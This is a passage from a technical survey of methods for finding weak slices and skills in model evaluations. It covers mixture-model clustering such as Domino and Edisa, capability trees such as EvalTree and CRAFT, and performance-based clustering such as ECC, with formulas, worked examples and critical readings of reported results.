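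HiBug2 and LADDER apply this idea to images. HiBug2 belongs to a group of methods that, according to *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026), first generate understandable concepts for a dataset and then check the model's performance on combinations of those concepts. LADDER has a language model propose attributes that might explain a classifier's errors.

Labelling many attributes costs more than labelling a single criterion. At SemSlicer's prices, 50 attribute values would cost between $13 and $478, although one prompt could cover several attributes at once. Labelling errors also accumulate. If labelling identifies 80% of the true members for each of two attributes, and the errors are independent, it identifies only 64% of the examples that have both. Combinations are also rarer than the individual attributes, and precision is usually worst for rare slices.

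The search is still limited to the proposed attributes. In the experiment by Repantis and colleagues, the model failed mostly on questions that needed three look-ups. If the language model proposing attributes had listed only the subjects of the questions, the search could not have found that slice.

### Why clustering needs both meaning and errors

Clustering doesn't require a list of attributes, but inputs with similar meanings can differ in difficulty. When Chung and colleagues ran k-means on the census data, the average effect size of the clusters was close to zero and sometimes negative. The algorithm didn't use the model's errors, so its clusters need not separate easy inputs from hard ones.

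The opposite approach is to group inputs by how the model handled them. For a toxicity classifier, one group would contain all the harmless comments it flagged. Those might include jokes, quotations from news reports and discussions of religion, each flagged for a different reason.

*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) groups text inputs using both their embeddings and the model's predicted probabilities. It joins the two for each input, links each input to its 15 nearest neighbours, and finds densely connected groups in the resulting network. It then looks for labels that are scarce in a group and has a language model write extra training examples with those labels.

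To test the combination, they retrained the model using different groupings and measured its score on the worst-performing known subgroup:

| Grouping based on | Disaster tweets | Business reviews | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning and predictions | 71.8 | 80.9 | 63.8 |
| Meaning only | 70.0 | 77.7 | 62.5 |
| Predictions only | 65.5 | 76.6 | 61.8 |
| Random groups | 70.8 | 80.0 | 61.1 |

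The first two columns show accuracy and the third shows F1. The combination did best on all three datasets, but random groups beat both single-signal groupings on the tweets and the reviews. The combination's lead over random groups was only 0.9 to 2.7 points, and its scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 1.2 points between runs. Retraining is also an indirect test, because better training examples can raise the score even if the groups mean little to a human reader.

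### Domino's mixture model

Domino is probably the best-known method for clustering on meaning and errors together. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, modelled the data as a mixture of groups. Each group has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical distribution of true labels and a typical distribution of predictions. The algorithm chooses the groups that maximise:

**ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(S = j) × P(zᵢ | S = j) × P(yᵢ | S = j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | S = j)^γ**

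Here *zᵢ* is the embedding of input *i*, *yᵢ* its true label and *ŷᵢ* the model's prediction. *P(S = j)* is the relative size of group *j*. The embeddings in a group follow a normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. The weight γ controls how much labels and predictions matter compared with embeddings. The formula assumes that the embedding, label and prediction are independent within a group.

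The *expectation-maximisation* algorithm resembles k-means with partial membership. It starts with provisional groups and calculates the probability that each input belongs to each one. It then re-estimates each group's size, centre, spread, labels and predictions, weighting each input by its probability of belonging to that group. It repeats both steps until the groups barely change.

The formula rewards groups whose members share a label and a prediction, so mistakes of the same type tend to end up together. It does not reward a high error rate. The evaluator then looks for groups in which the usual prediction differs from the usual label.

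Suppose a classifier flags a harmless comment about religion as toxic. Group A contains comments about religion, of which the classifier flags 10%. Group B contains comments on a neighbouring topic, of which it flags 90%. The groups are equally large and have the same share of harmless comments. If the comment's embedding is 20 times as likely under A as under B, the odds in favour of A are 20 × (0.1/0.9)^γ:

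| Weight γ | Probability of group A | Probability of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |

A weight of 0 groups the comment with others on the same subject, while a weight of 2 groups it with others that have the same kind of error.

Real embeddings need larger weights because they have hundreds of coordinates. If an embedding has 100 coordinates and each is 10% more likely under A, the whole embedding is nearly 14,000 times as likely under A. γ would then have to be above 4 for the prediction to outweigh the embedding.

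### Variants, and a test on images

Several related methods use different information to form the groups. GEORGE, by Sohoni and colleagues (2020), reduces the tested model's internal representations to two dimensions and clusters them separately within each class, so it uses the true label but not the prediction. Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues (2022), searches for dense regions of the representation space where the loss is high. Eyuboglu and colleagues took the idea of an error-aware search from Spotlight. Like GEORGE, PlaneSpot starts with a two-dimensional map of the model's representations, but it adds the model's confidence and fits a mixture model.

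Most of this work began with images. Domino uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same embedding space, so Domino can also suggest a phrase to describe each group of images.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which a model did badly on a known slice of photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. The model did badly because the slice was rare in the training data, broke a correlation that the model might rely on, or had many wrong labels. Domino accurately identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

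They also measured *precision-at-10*, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the known slice. For photographs with rare or mislabelled slices, Domino's mixture model scored 0.64, about twice the score of GEORGE, the next-best method, with the same embeddings. But on slices that broke a correlation, a simple baseline that sorted inputs by true label and prediction did better. If a bird detector relies on the sky, most of the images it mistakes for birds will show sky, so the type of error alone is nearly enough to identify the slice.

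### From images to text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) adapts Domino to text. Its method, Edisa, replaces the true label in the mixture with an *error distance*, the true label minus the predicted probabilities. If a comment is toxic and the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.2 and "harmless" 0.8, the error distance is (0.8, −0.8). A near miss gives values closer to zero, so Edisa can separate confident mistakes from doubtful ones.

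Their benchmark, DEIM, has nine classification datasets, covering tasks such as judging grammar, sentiment and toxicity. The tested models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all far weaker than current language models. In one test, Edisa learned groups from labelled data and then used them to pick out new inputs that the model would probably get wrong. The table shows what share of the selected inputs the model did get wrong, averaged over the datasets:

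| Selection method | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63.3% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| Domino | 50.7% | 46.7% | 37.7% |
| Inputs with the lowest confidence | 51.3% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| Random inputs | 31.2% | 31.6% | 18.1% |

Choosing the inputs on which the model was least confident worked better than Domino and requires no clustering. Edisa beat this baseline by 12 points for BERT but only 4 for ELECTRA, the most accurate of the three models. Hua and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA made too few mistakes for Edisa to learn from, which would be a greater problem with today's models.

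Predicting errors is also easier than finding slices that a person can understand. One example of such a slice is a set of ungrammatical sentences with badly formed superlatives, such as "a kindest answer", that the model accepted as correct. To test whether the methods could find such patterns, Hua and colleagues took mistakes that shared a known feature, such as negation, and mixed them with random inputs. Both methods did poorly at recovering the mistakes, with an average F1 of 29.2% for Edisa and 28.1% for Domino.

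A second test used the original datasets and measured how well groups matched linguistic features associated with errors. The score is the groups' combined purity and completeness multiplied by the share of features found. Hua and colleagues report an average of 21.7 for Edisa, but applying their formula to their results for each dataset gives 17.5. The same formula gives 14.5 for a version that used only meaning and 13.1 for one that used only errors. The meaning-only version had better groups than Edisa on five of the nine datasets, but it scored lower overall because it found fewer features on seven.

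### Comparing two language models

Unlike a classification question, a free-text prompt may have many acceptable continuations, so *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for text on which one language model predicts the next word better than another. It records the probability each model gives to every word in context, across about 80 million words of existing web pages, code, books and academic papers.

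Tjuatja and Neubig represented each word as a vector of 768 embedding coordinates and two probabilities, one from each model. Because there were only two probabilities, an algorithm could represent the data well without using them, so the researchers scaled them up until they made up 70% of each vector's total magnitude.

They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns many features and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. It had 3,000 features and used an average of 50 per word. Each slice consisted of up to 50 words that activated a given feature most strongly. Unlike in k-means, a word could belong to several slices because it could activate several features.

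Tjuatja and Neubig kept a feature only if the typical difference between the models' probabilities exceeded 0.1, or if one model typically gave the words more than 2.7 times the probability that the other did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed a label for each group, and the researchers corrected or removed labels that did not fit.

The resulting slices can be very narrow, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. Among versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, the larger models were better at archaic spelling and dialect, and the chat models were better at some features of conversation. The method also found differences between the smaller Llama and OLMo models, whose average performance was almost identical.

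Tjuatja and Neubig judged the slices mainly by reading them. They also used the same text to learn the features and to choose those with large differences, so some of the differences may be smaller on new text. A higher probability for the original author's word does not necessarily mean a better answer to a user. The chat models predicted the text worse overall than the base models they came from.

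### Asking a person about a few inputs

Clustering uses no human judgement until the groups are complete. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) proposed using it while slices are being discovered. An evaluator labels a few inputs as in or out of a slice, a classifier learns from those labels, and an algorithm chooses which input the evaluator should label next. This is called *active learning*, and the algorithm usually chooses the inputs whose classification is least certain.

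One study simulated the evaluator with existing annotations of online comments and represented the comments with internal activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Requesting labels for uncertain cases gave higher accuracy with fewer labels than choosing cases at random or for variety. On a slice based on readers' "disagree" reactions, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of those available.

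That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is, because a classifier that labels every example "out" is very accurate on a rare slice. Zhang and colleagues also chose the best result from several set-ups. With a simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for slices such as comments about women or Christians, but fewer than 1,000 labels hardly improved accuracy on some of the reaction slices.

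The experiment measured how well the classifier recognised members of a slice that people had already defined, not whether the model was less accurate at detecting toxicity in those comments. Active learning may therefore be most useful after clustering or a chance observation has suggested a slice, when the evaluator can recognise its members but cannot yet state the criterion that defines it.

### Clustering on behaviour and on learned concepts

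An embedding of the input may contain little information about why a model fails. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that fix software bugs and grouped test cases by what the agent did. They used the agent's logs to calculate measures such as how much it jumped between exploring the code, editing it and testing the change. They then searched for groups with similar behaviour and consistent success or failure, using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates.

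They report that their groups were substantially more consistent in success or failure than those from two standard clustering methods, and at least comparable in coherence. The search optimised directly for consistency, so some advantage was likely. One of the behavioural measures was also the share of the correct files that the agent edited, which is itself a good indication of whether it succeeded. Groups defined by such measures may be closer to failure modes than to kinds of input.

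Konforti and colleagues tested their method, CB-SLICE, only on images. It requires a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "blonde hair", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. An evaluator can change one predicted concept and see how the predicted class changes.

CB-SLICE first finds the concepts that would most change the model's wrong answers if altered. It then clusters the misclassified images by the model's scores for those concepts, using a mixture model. Two extra terms favor groups whose images share both true and predicted concepts. Finally, it describes each group by the concepts that would most change which images belong to it if altered.

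Konforti and colleagues compared it with other methods on four datasets, each with two known slices. The table shows precision-at-10 when the model learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards:

| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Sums of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
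| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| k-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The comparison favours CB-SLICE because the model's list of concepts included the properties that defined the known slices, such as the background behind a bird. CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, which makes groups with many errors easier to find but leaves out the correct answers needed to calculate an error rate.

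The bird dataset shows why those correct answers matter. One of its known slices is land birds photographed over water, and the model still classified about 80% of them correctly. In one group of misclassified land birds, CB-SLICE found that the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size", a property that usually belongs to water birds in these data. This explanation is more specific than the background alone, and it uses concepts that affect the model's answer. But the method requires a concept bottleneck model, which an evaluator would first have to train or build on top of an existing network.

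### How the settings change the groups

Clustering can give quite different slices from the same data and the same errors. One reason is the number of groups. In the earlier example of 1,000 test items, 40 items have a 50% error rate and the rest about 3%. Suppose a clustering algorithm keeps similar items together and makes groups of equal size:

| Number of groups | Items per group | What happens to the 40-item slice |
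|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | It shares a group with 60 other items, and the group's error rate is about 22% |
| 25 | 40 | It has its own group, with an error rate of 50% |
| 100 | 10 | It splits into four groups, with an average error rate of 50% |

With 100 groups, chance also becomes a problem, because three or four of the 96 groups outside the slice would have an error rate of at least 20% by luck.

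The number of groups can be chosen automatically. For most of the methods they compared, Konforti and colleagues used the *silhouette score*, which is higher when points are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. When calculated on embeddings alone, it is higher for groups with well-separated meanings, whether or not their error rates differ. For CB-SLICE they suggest adding groups until the training loss stops improving, which happened at between 5 and 10 groups on the digit data. Rao and colleagues varied a setting that controls how finely their method divides the data, and accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup of disaster tweets stayed between 70.6% and 71.8%. The setting had fairly little effect on this final measure, although the groups themselves may have changed more.

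The choice of embedding matters at least as much. When Eyuboglu and colleagues tested trained image classifiers, CLIP and an image-only embedding worked equally well, and both scored nearly 15 points higher on precision-at-10 than the classifier's own internal representations. The difference was much smaller for slices that broke a correlation, probably because a classifier that relies on a cue such as the sky has to represent it. A classifier's own representations may therefore suit a search for misleading cues, while a general embedding is better for distinctions the classifier never learned.

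Using more of the embedding can make the result worse. Edisa normally compresses each embedding to 128 numbers. Without compression, the embedding's 1,024 numbers overwhelmed the information about errors. Edisa then selected only one input from the grammar dataset as likely to be misclassified, and the model had classified it correctly.

The best weight on errors depends on what the groups are for. Hua and colleagues gave the error distance a weight of 0.1 when predicting mistakes on new inputs, and 1 when explaining mistakes already known. Groups that depend heavily on the error distance are hard to recognise among new inputs, which have no known labels. On a question-answering dataset, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the share of selected inputs that the model actually got wrong from 60% to 37%, which was below the lowest-confidence baseline.

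Because of this sensitivity, an evaluator should treat a cluster as a suggestion for a criterion. If a cluster seems to consist of questions about exchange rates, the evaluator can label a holdout set with a slicing function for "the question involves an exchange rate". The error gap on that set does not depend on where the algorithm drew the cluster's boundary.

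## Grouping benchmark items by the skill they require

Clustering texts by similarity usually groups them by topic, but questions on the same topic can require very different skills. For example, an exam might have three questions. The first gives the base and height of a triangle and asks for its area. The second gives two sides of a triangle and the angle between them and asks for the third side. The third asks how far apart two ships are after leaving a harbour in different directions. The first two share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings are probably close together. But the first needs only simple arithmetic, while the second and third need the law of cosines.

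Accuracy can vary a lot from skill to skill. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 75.1% of the MATH questions that involve counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that involve analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Those two groups differ in topic as well as skill. *SCAN* (2026), an evaluation of 21 models, also reports that the performance of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models differed widely between narrower skills within a single category.

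Several methods use a language model to describe the skill each item requires, then cluster the descriptions, much as Jung and colleagues did with topics.

People can check topics more easily than skills, though. Few readers would dispute that a question is about triangles. But a student could solve the second triangle question with coordinates and Pythagoras' theorem, so "requires the law of cosines" describes one solution, not strictly the question.

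### How EvalTree builds a capability tree

A *capability tree* is a hierarchy of skills, from broad to specific, with benchmark items attached to each skill. EvalTree builds one in four stages:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its reference solution and writes a short phrase for the skill required, leaving out the question's details. For the ships, it might write "applying the law of cosines to find a distance".
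2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a vector.
3. K-means splits all the vectors into clusters, then splits each cluster again, and so on down to single questions.
4. GPT-4o mini names the groups from the bottom up. It reads the descriptions of a node's children and writes one phrase that covers them all.

At every split, EvalTree tries each number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score. For a single question, the score is:

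**Silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)**

Here *a* is the question's average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A clustering's score is the average over its questions. If no clustering has a positive score, EvalTree stops splitting and attaches the questions directly to the node.

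These stages don't use the tested model's answers, so the same tree can serve every model. However, a single weakness can be spread over many branches. If a model fails whenever a solution takes more than five steps, and the phrases describe only the mathematics involved, the questions it fails will be scattered over the whole tree. Each question also gets only one phrase and one place in the tree, even if it requires two skills. The phrase also depends on the reference solution. Two of the study's benchmarks, MMLU and CollegeMath, supply only final answers, so Zeng and colleagues used solutions from GPT-4o mini, some of which may be wrong.

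### Extracting the weak nodes

EvalTree then calculates the tested model's accuracy at every node and searches from the top of the tree for nodes where it is too low. The user sets a threshold, τ. A binomial test gives the probability that a model whose true accuracy was τ would do this badly by luck, and a node passes if that probability is below 5%. (Zeng and colleagues do not correct for running many such tests, and leave the user to allow for it in choosing τ.)

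Passing is not enough for EvalTree to report a node. Every child with at least 20 questions must pass too. Zeng and colleagues explain the rule with a model that is weak at algebra overall, but only because it is bad at abstract algebra. With invented numbers and a threshold of 50%, the example might look like this:

| Node | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Significantly below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
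| Algebra | 100 | 39 | 39% | Yes (probability 1.8%) |
| Four basic operations | 40 | 30 | 75% | No |
| Abstract algebra | 60 | 9 | 15% | Yes (far below 0.1%) |

A developer who read only the first row might collect training questions from all of algebra, and 40% of them would cover something the model already does well. Because the basic operations fail the test, EvalTree does not report "algebra". It moves down a level and reports "abstract algebra" if the same rule holds for that node's children. It ignores everything below a reported node, so no question appears in two reported weaknesses.

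The rule can miss a weakness that is spread evenly across a skill's children. Suppose a skill has ten children with 20 questions each, and the model gets 7 right in every one. Its accuracy on the skill is 35%, which is clearly below 50% given 200 questions. But a model with a true accuracy of 50% would get 7 or fewer out of 20 right 13% of the time, so the result for each child is too weak to pass the test. EvalTree therefore reports neither the skill nor any of its children. Raising the threshold to 60% solves the problem here, because the probability for each child falls to 2%. Running the search at several thresholds is therefore worthwhile.

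Small nodes cause the opposite problem. Children with fewer than 20 questions cannot keep their parent from being reported, so a parent with three children of 19 questions each could be reported even if the model had answered nearly every question in one of them correctly.

The test also compares accuracy with a fixed threshold τ rather than with accuracy on the rest of the data. If τ is well above the model's overall accuracy, EvalTree may report most of the benchmark as weak. If a model is 95% accurate overall and 80% accurate on one skill, a threshold of 50% will not flag that skill as weak.

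### Planted weaknesses

Nobody knows a real model's full list of weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues invented a model whose weaknesses they had chosen. They wrote ten descriptions of mathematical skills, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. GPT-4o mini decided which MATH questions required each skill. The researchers then drew a right or wrong answer for every question at random, with this probability of a right answer:

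**P(correct) = 0.7 × dᵐ**

Here *m* is the number of planted weaknesses that the question tests, and *d* sets their severity. With *d* = 0.2, the imaginary model gets 70% of ordinary questions right, 14% of questions that test one planted weakness, and 2.8% of those that test two.

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff prompts a language model with samples of failed and solved questions to identify what the failures have in common. QualEval, by Murahari and colleagues (2024), produces a flat list of skills. Its code was not public, so Zeng and colleagues wrote their own version. In their version, a language model reads the benchmark 20 questions at a time, lists the skills involved, and merges the lists until 20 skills remain. It then rates how relevant each skill is to each question, from 1 to 5. An optimisation program assigns every question to two skills,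 maximising total relevance while keeping each skill's share of the questions roughly in proportion to its ratings. The method reports the skills on which the tested model has the lowest accuracy as weaknesses.

Each method reported ten weaknesses. Precision is the share of a reported weakness's questions that test any planted weakness, averaged over the ten reported weaknesses. Recall is the share of a planted weakness's questions that fall under any reported weakness, averaged over the planted weaknesses.

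| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 70.6% | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| TextDiff | 47.9% | 94.5% | 63.6% |
| QualEval | 34.9% | 99.8% | 51.8% |

QualEval found almost everything because its descriptions were broad. Where EvalTree reported Vieta's formulas, QualEval reported solving linear, polynomial and quadratic equations. But four of EvalTree's ten descriptions were about factorising numbers or expressions, and none clearly described geometric probability, the subject of two planted weaknesses.

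The set-up somewhat favors EvalTree. The planted weaknesses were all skills, phrased much like the ones EvalTree generates. The same language model also wrote EvalTree's annotations and decided which questions belonged to each planted weakness. A weakness such as "long questions" or "questions with misleading details" would have been a harder test.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the methods on real models and checked the results on questions not used in the search. EvalTree again found the skills with the lowest accuracy. In a further check, they placed new questions in the tree by writing a skill phrase for each, embedding it and following the nearest cluster centre down from the top. Accuracy on new questions that landed in weak nodes was generally below τ, and it fell further as they lowered τ. This is good evidence that the weaknesses were not specific to the questions used to find them,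 at least for the four benchmarks and the mostly small models in the study.

EvalTree also cost much less than the other methods. Finding 20 weaknesses in MATH cost about 20 times as much with TextDiff and about 8 times as much with QualEval. EvalTree needs one annotation per question and one summary per group, however many weaknesses it reports. QualEval has to rate every question against every skill, so 4,000 questions and 20 skills require 80,000 ratings, each with a written justification. TextDiff has to check every question against each weakness it proposes. This check is what a slicing function does, and an evaluator who wanted to test EvalTree's descriptions, and not only its clusters, would have to run similar checks afterwards.

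### Training on the weaknesses found

If a slice describes a real weakness, training on similar questions should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. With a threshold of 40%, EvalTree reported nine weaknesses on MATH. GPT-4o mini wrote new training questions and their answers, using one of the nine descriptions and five example questions from that node for each new question. A comparison model trained on questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from a generic description of mathematical reasoning. Each training set had only 128 questions.

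EvalTree's guidance raised Llama's accuracy on 1,000 test questions from 48.7% to 52.4%. That gain of 3.7 points was 2.5 times the gain from generic guidance. Guidance from TextDiff and QualEval also helped less than EvalTree's. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming, EvalTree's guidance raised another small model's accuracy from 29.2% to 36.9%.

The result shows that the weak nodes help in choosing what to train on. It is much weaker evidence that they describe the model's weaknesses correctly, because the researchers measured accuracy on the whole test set, and the training could have improved skills other than the nine weak ones. Nine specific descriptions may also produce more varied or more difficult questions than one generic description. The study did not control for this by training on questions from the tree's strong nodes or from nodes chosen at random. The comparisons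 with TextDiff and QualEval are a partial substitute, since their descriptions are also specific, but they are broader.

The lead over generic guidance also deserves some caution, since it is about 22 questions out of 1,000. Zeng and colleagues repeated each training run five times, which accounts for luck in training but not for the choice of test questions. At least on MATH, the benefit did not depend on the exact grouping. When they built the tree with a different clustering algorithm, accuracy on MATH was 52.9%, slightly higher than with the standard tree, but accuracy on DS-1000 was only 33.4%.

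### Pooling skills across benchmarks

A flat list of skills is less flexible than a tree, but it makes benchmarks easier to combine. In *Unearthing Skill-level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) had a model write out its reasoning for each of 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, then extracted the skills from that text. Many skills occurred in several benchmarks, so the researchers could assemble hundreds of "skill-slices". It is hard to study a skill with only ten questions from one benchmark, but 12 benchmarks together might supply a hundred.

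Three leading models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, differed by only 0.4% in overall accuracy, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. These are striking examples from hundreds of slices, so chance may have exaggerated the differences. Moayeri and colleagues found more convincing evidence by sending each held-out question to whichever model was strongest on the relevant skills. This improved accuracy by 3%, whereas differences due to chance would not have carried over to new questions.

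*SkillVerse* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to criticise each of the tested model's responses, then organises the criticisms into a tree. Two questions that require the same skill can therefore end up in different parts of the tree if the tested model handled them differently. As in Muse and colleagues' study of software agents, this brings the groups closer to failure modes, and it can capture problems that no reference solution would reveal, such as an answer that is correct but ignores the requested format. However, the criticising model's mistakes can affect the groups as well as the scores.

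### Grouping grading criteria

A single answer can be good in some respects and bad in others. A response to a finance question might identify the right line in the accounts but make an error in the division and leave out the currency. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups grading criteria instead of questions. This requires a benchmark with *rubrics*, lists of separate requirements that a good answer should meet. The paper uses PRBench, which has 1,161 finance and legal questions and 20,443 criteria, or about 18 per question.

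CRAFT uses a language model to describe the skill needed to meet each criterion. It keeps finance and law separate, along with PRBench's existing subcategories, and builds a tree inside each. K-means forms the smallest groups. A language model then proposes broader skills, merges the overlapping ones and assigns each small group to one of them. This process repeats until few enough groups remain. The finished tree had six levels. A question can appear in many parts of the tree because it has many criteria, so CRAFT's groups are not strictly slices.

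Another language model judges whether the tested model's answer meets each criterion, which gives a pass rate for every node. CRAFT considers only nodes with more than 30 criteria. It starts with a very low pass-rate threshold and raises the threshold gradually until it has found enough weak nodes. After selecting a node, CRAFT excludes all the nodes above and below that node.

Raising the threshold gradually has much the same effect as EvalTree's rule about children. In the algebra example, "abstract algebra" at 15% qualifies well before "algebra" at 39%, and selecting it rules out its parent. However, CRAFT has no significance test, and 30 criteria are weaker evidence than 30 questions because several criteria may apply to the same answer, and one early mistake could make that answer fail all of them.

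To test the method, Gupta and colleagues trained four small open models on up to 1,000 synthetic examples aimed at the weak nodes. They compared this with examples aimed at EvalTree's weak nodes and with examples based on random questions from the same field. None of the 13 test benchmarks shared questions with PRBench. The table shows average scores:

| Model | Finance: random | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT | Law: random | Law: EvalTree | Law: CRAFT |
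|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT has the highest average in seven of the eight comparisons, but its lead is clearly larger than the variation in scores when the same trained model answers the questions again in only three: Qwen3-4B on finance, and Llama on both domains. Even that variation understates the noise, because it leaves out differences between training runs. CRAFT also does much worse on some individual tests. On TAT-QA, which tests calculations from tables and text, Qwen3-8B scored 36.5 after training on CRAFT's examples and 48.8 after training on random ones. Gupta and colleagues don't report scores for the models before training, so it is unclear whether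 any of the three approaches improved them.

In this table, EvalTree's guidance beat random examples in only five of the eight comparisons, and its average advantage over all eight was 0.7 points. This test differed from the one on MATH in using long professional answers and test benchmarks in other formats, and a rival team ran it. Still, it suggests that the benefit of training on weak skills may not transfer easily.

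Gupta and colleagues also tested selecting weak nodes from a single level of the tree, either the most specific or the one above it, and trained Qwen3-4B and Llama on those. Selecting from all levels did better in every case, and neither single level was consistently second. On law, Llama averaged 50.3 with nodes from all levels, and 43.6 and 40.1 with nodes from a single level. Both single-level scores are below the 46.9 it scored after training on random examples, so targeting badly chosen weaknesses may be worse than targeting none. However, Qwen3-4B's score on law with the standard method is 50.4 in this experiment and 53.0 in the main one, so a difference of two or three points may mean little.

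### Grouping by how models perform

All these methods assume that a language model can recognise which items make similar demands. In *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026) doubt that meaning alone is enough to identify these items. They argue that a label such as "mathematics" covers tasks ranging from recalling a fact to working through a long derivation, while questions that need the same kind of derivation may appear under several subjects. Their method, ECC, uses the performance of many models to help form the groups, because the same models should do well on questions that make the same demands.

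ECC starts with comparisons of two models' answers to the same question. Within each cluster, it gives every model a strength, θ, and predicts the winner with the *Bradley-Terry* formula:

**P(model j beats model i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − θᵢ))**

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model with an advantage of 1 has a 73% chance. Each cluster has its own set of strengths, so a model can lead in one cluster and trail in another. Each cluster also has a centre in the embedding space, as in k-means.

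A question can belong partly to several clusters. Its membership of a cluster depends on how well the cluster's strengths predict the comparisons for that question, and on how close the question's embedding is to the centre:

**Membership ∝ exp(−(comparison loss − λ × similarity) / T)**

Better predictions give a lower comparison loss, and a coin toss would score 0.69. The weight λ, normally 3, controls the influence of meaning. T, normally 0.1, controls how evenly membership is shared. ECC alternates between updating the memberships and updating the clusters' strengths and centres.

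Suppose an invented question is slightly closer in meaning to cluster A, but cluster B predicts its comparisons better:

| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Comparison loss | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Loss minus 3 × similarity | −1.15 | −1.24 |
| Membership | 29% | 71% |

Without comparisons, the same formula would have given A 65%. Domino and Edisa also combine meaning with performance, but they use one model's errors, whereas ECC uses data on which models do better than others.

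Wu, Silwal and Zhang used three collections of results, each covering between 11 and 16 models. They formed 30 clusters from 80% of the questions, with seven comparisons per question, and tried to predict comparisons on the rest. The table shows the average reduction in prediction loss relative to a single ranking for all questions:

| Clusters formed from | New questions assigned by meaning | Assigned by meaning and one comparison |
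|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| Comparisons | 3.5% | 24.8% |
| Both (ECC) | 7.0% | 26.1% |

ECC's headline lead of 18.02 percentage points over clusters based on meaning comes from a test in which ECC had already seen one comparison between two models' answers to the new question. Without that comparison, the lead is about one point. ECC also beat the subject labels that come with MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH by an average of 17.64 points, but again only ECC had the extra comparison. The subject labels were hardly better than a single ranking, and on MMLU, which has 57 subjects, they were worse.

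Clusters based on meaning and clusters based on comparisons agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical grouping. For example, within a group of advanced chemistry questions, ECC separated those that asked for conclusions from measurements, such as infrared spectra, from those that asked for a design that met several constraints, such as a drug aimed at a particular type of bacterium. It also grouped some of the chemistry questions with questions about liquid crystals, apparently because both asked how changing one quantity affects another. These explanations are plausible, but GPT-5.2 wrote them after seeing the groups, and a capable language model can find a theme in most collections of questions.

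This is a serious objection to grouping by topic, but it is unclear how well it applies to EvalTree. Wu, Silwal and Zhang embedded the text of the questions. EvalTree instead embeds descriptions of the skills, which is meant to remove the surface similarity they object to, and they did not test this approach. The models' relative performance may also reflect something other than skill. If one company's models write longer answers and the judge prefers length, questions that invite long answers could form a cluster.

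ECC is better suited to choosing between models than to finding one model's weaknesses. By default it leaves out ties, so a question that every model gets wrong contributes nothing, however important the failure. Its clusters also aren't defined in words, so an evaluator has to run two models on a new question and judge which did better to place it reliably.

Wu, Silwal and Zhang used a check that would be useful for capability trees. They divided each cluster's questions into five random parts, ranked the models separately on each part, and measured how well the rankings agreed. The rankings agreed more for clusters formed with comparisons than for clusters formed from meaning alone. An evaluator with results from several models could do the same for a node such as "abstract algebra". If the rankings disagree more than the small number of questions would explain, the node probably mixes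 questions that require different skills.

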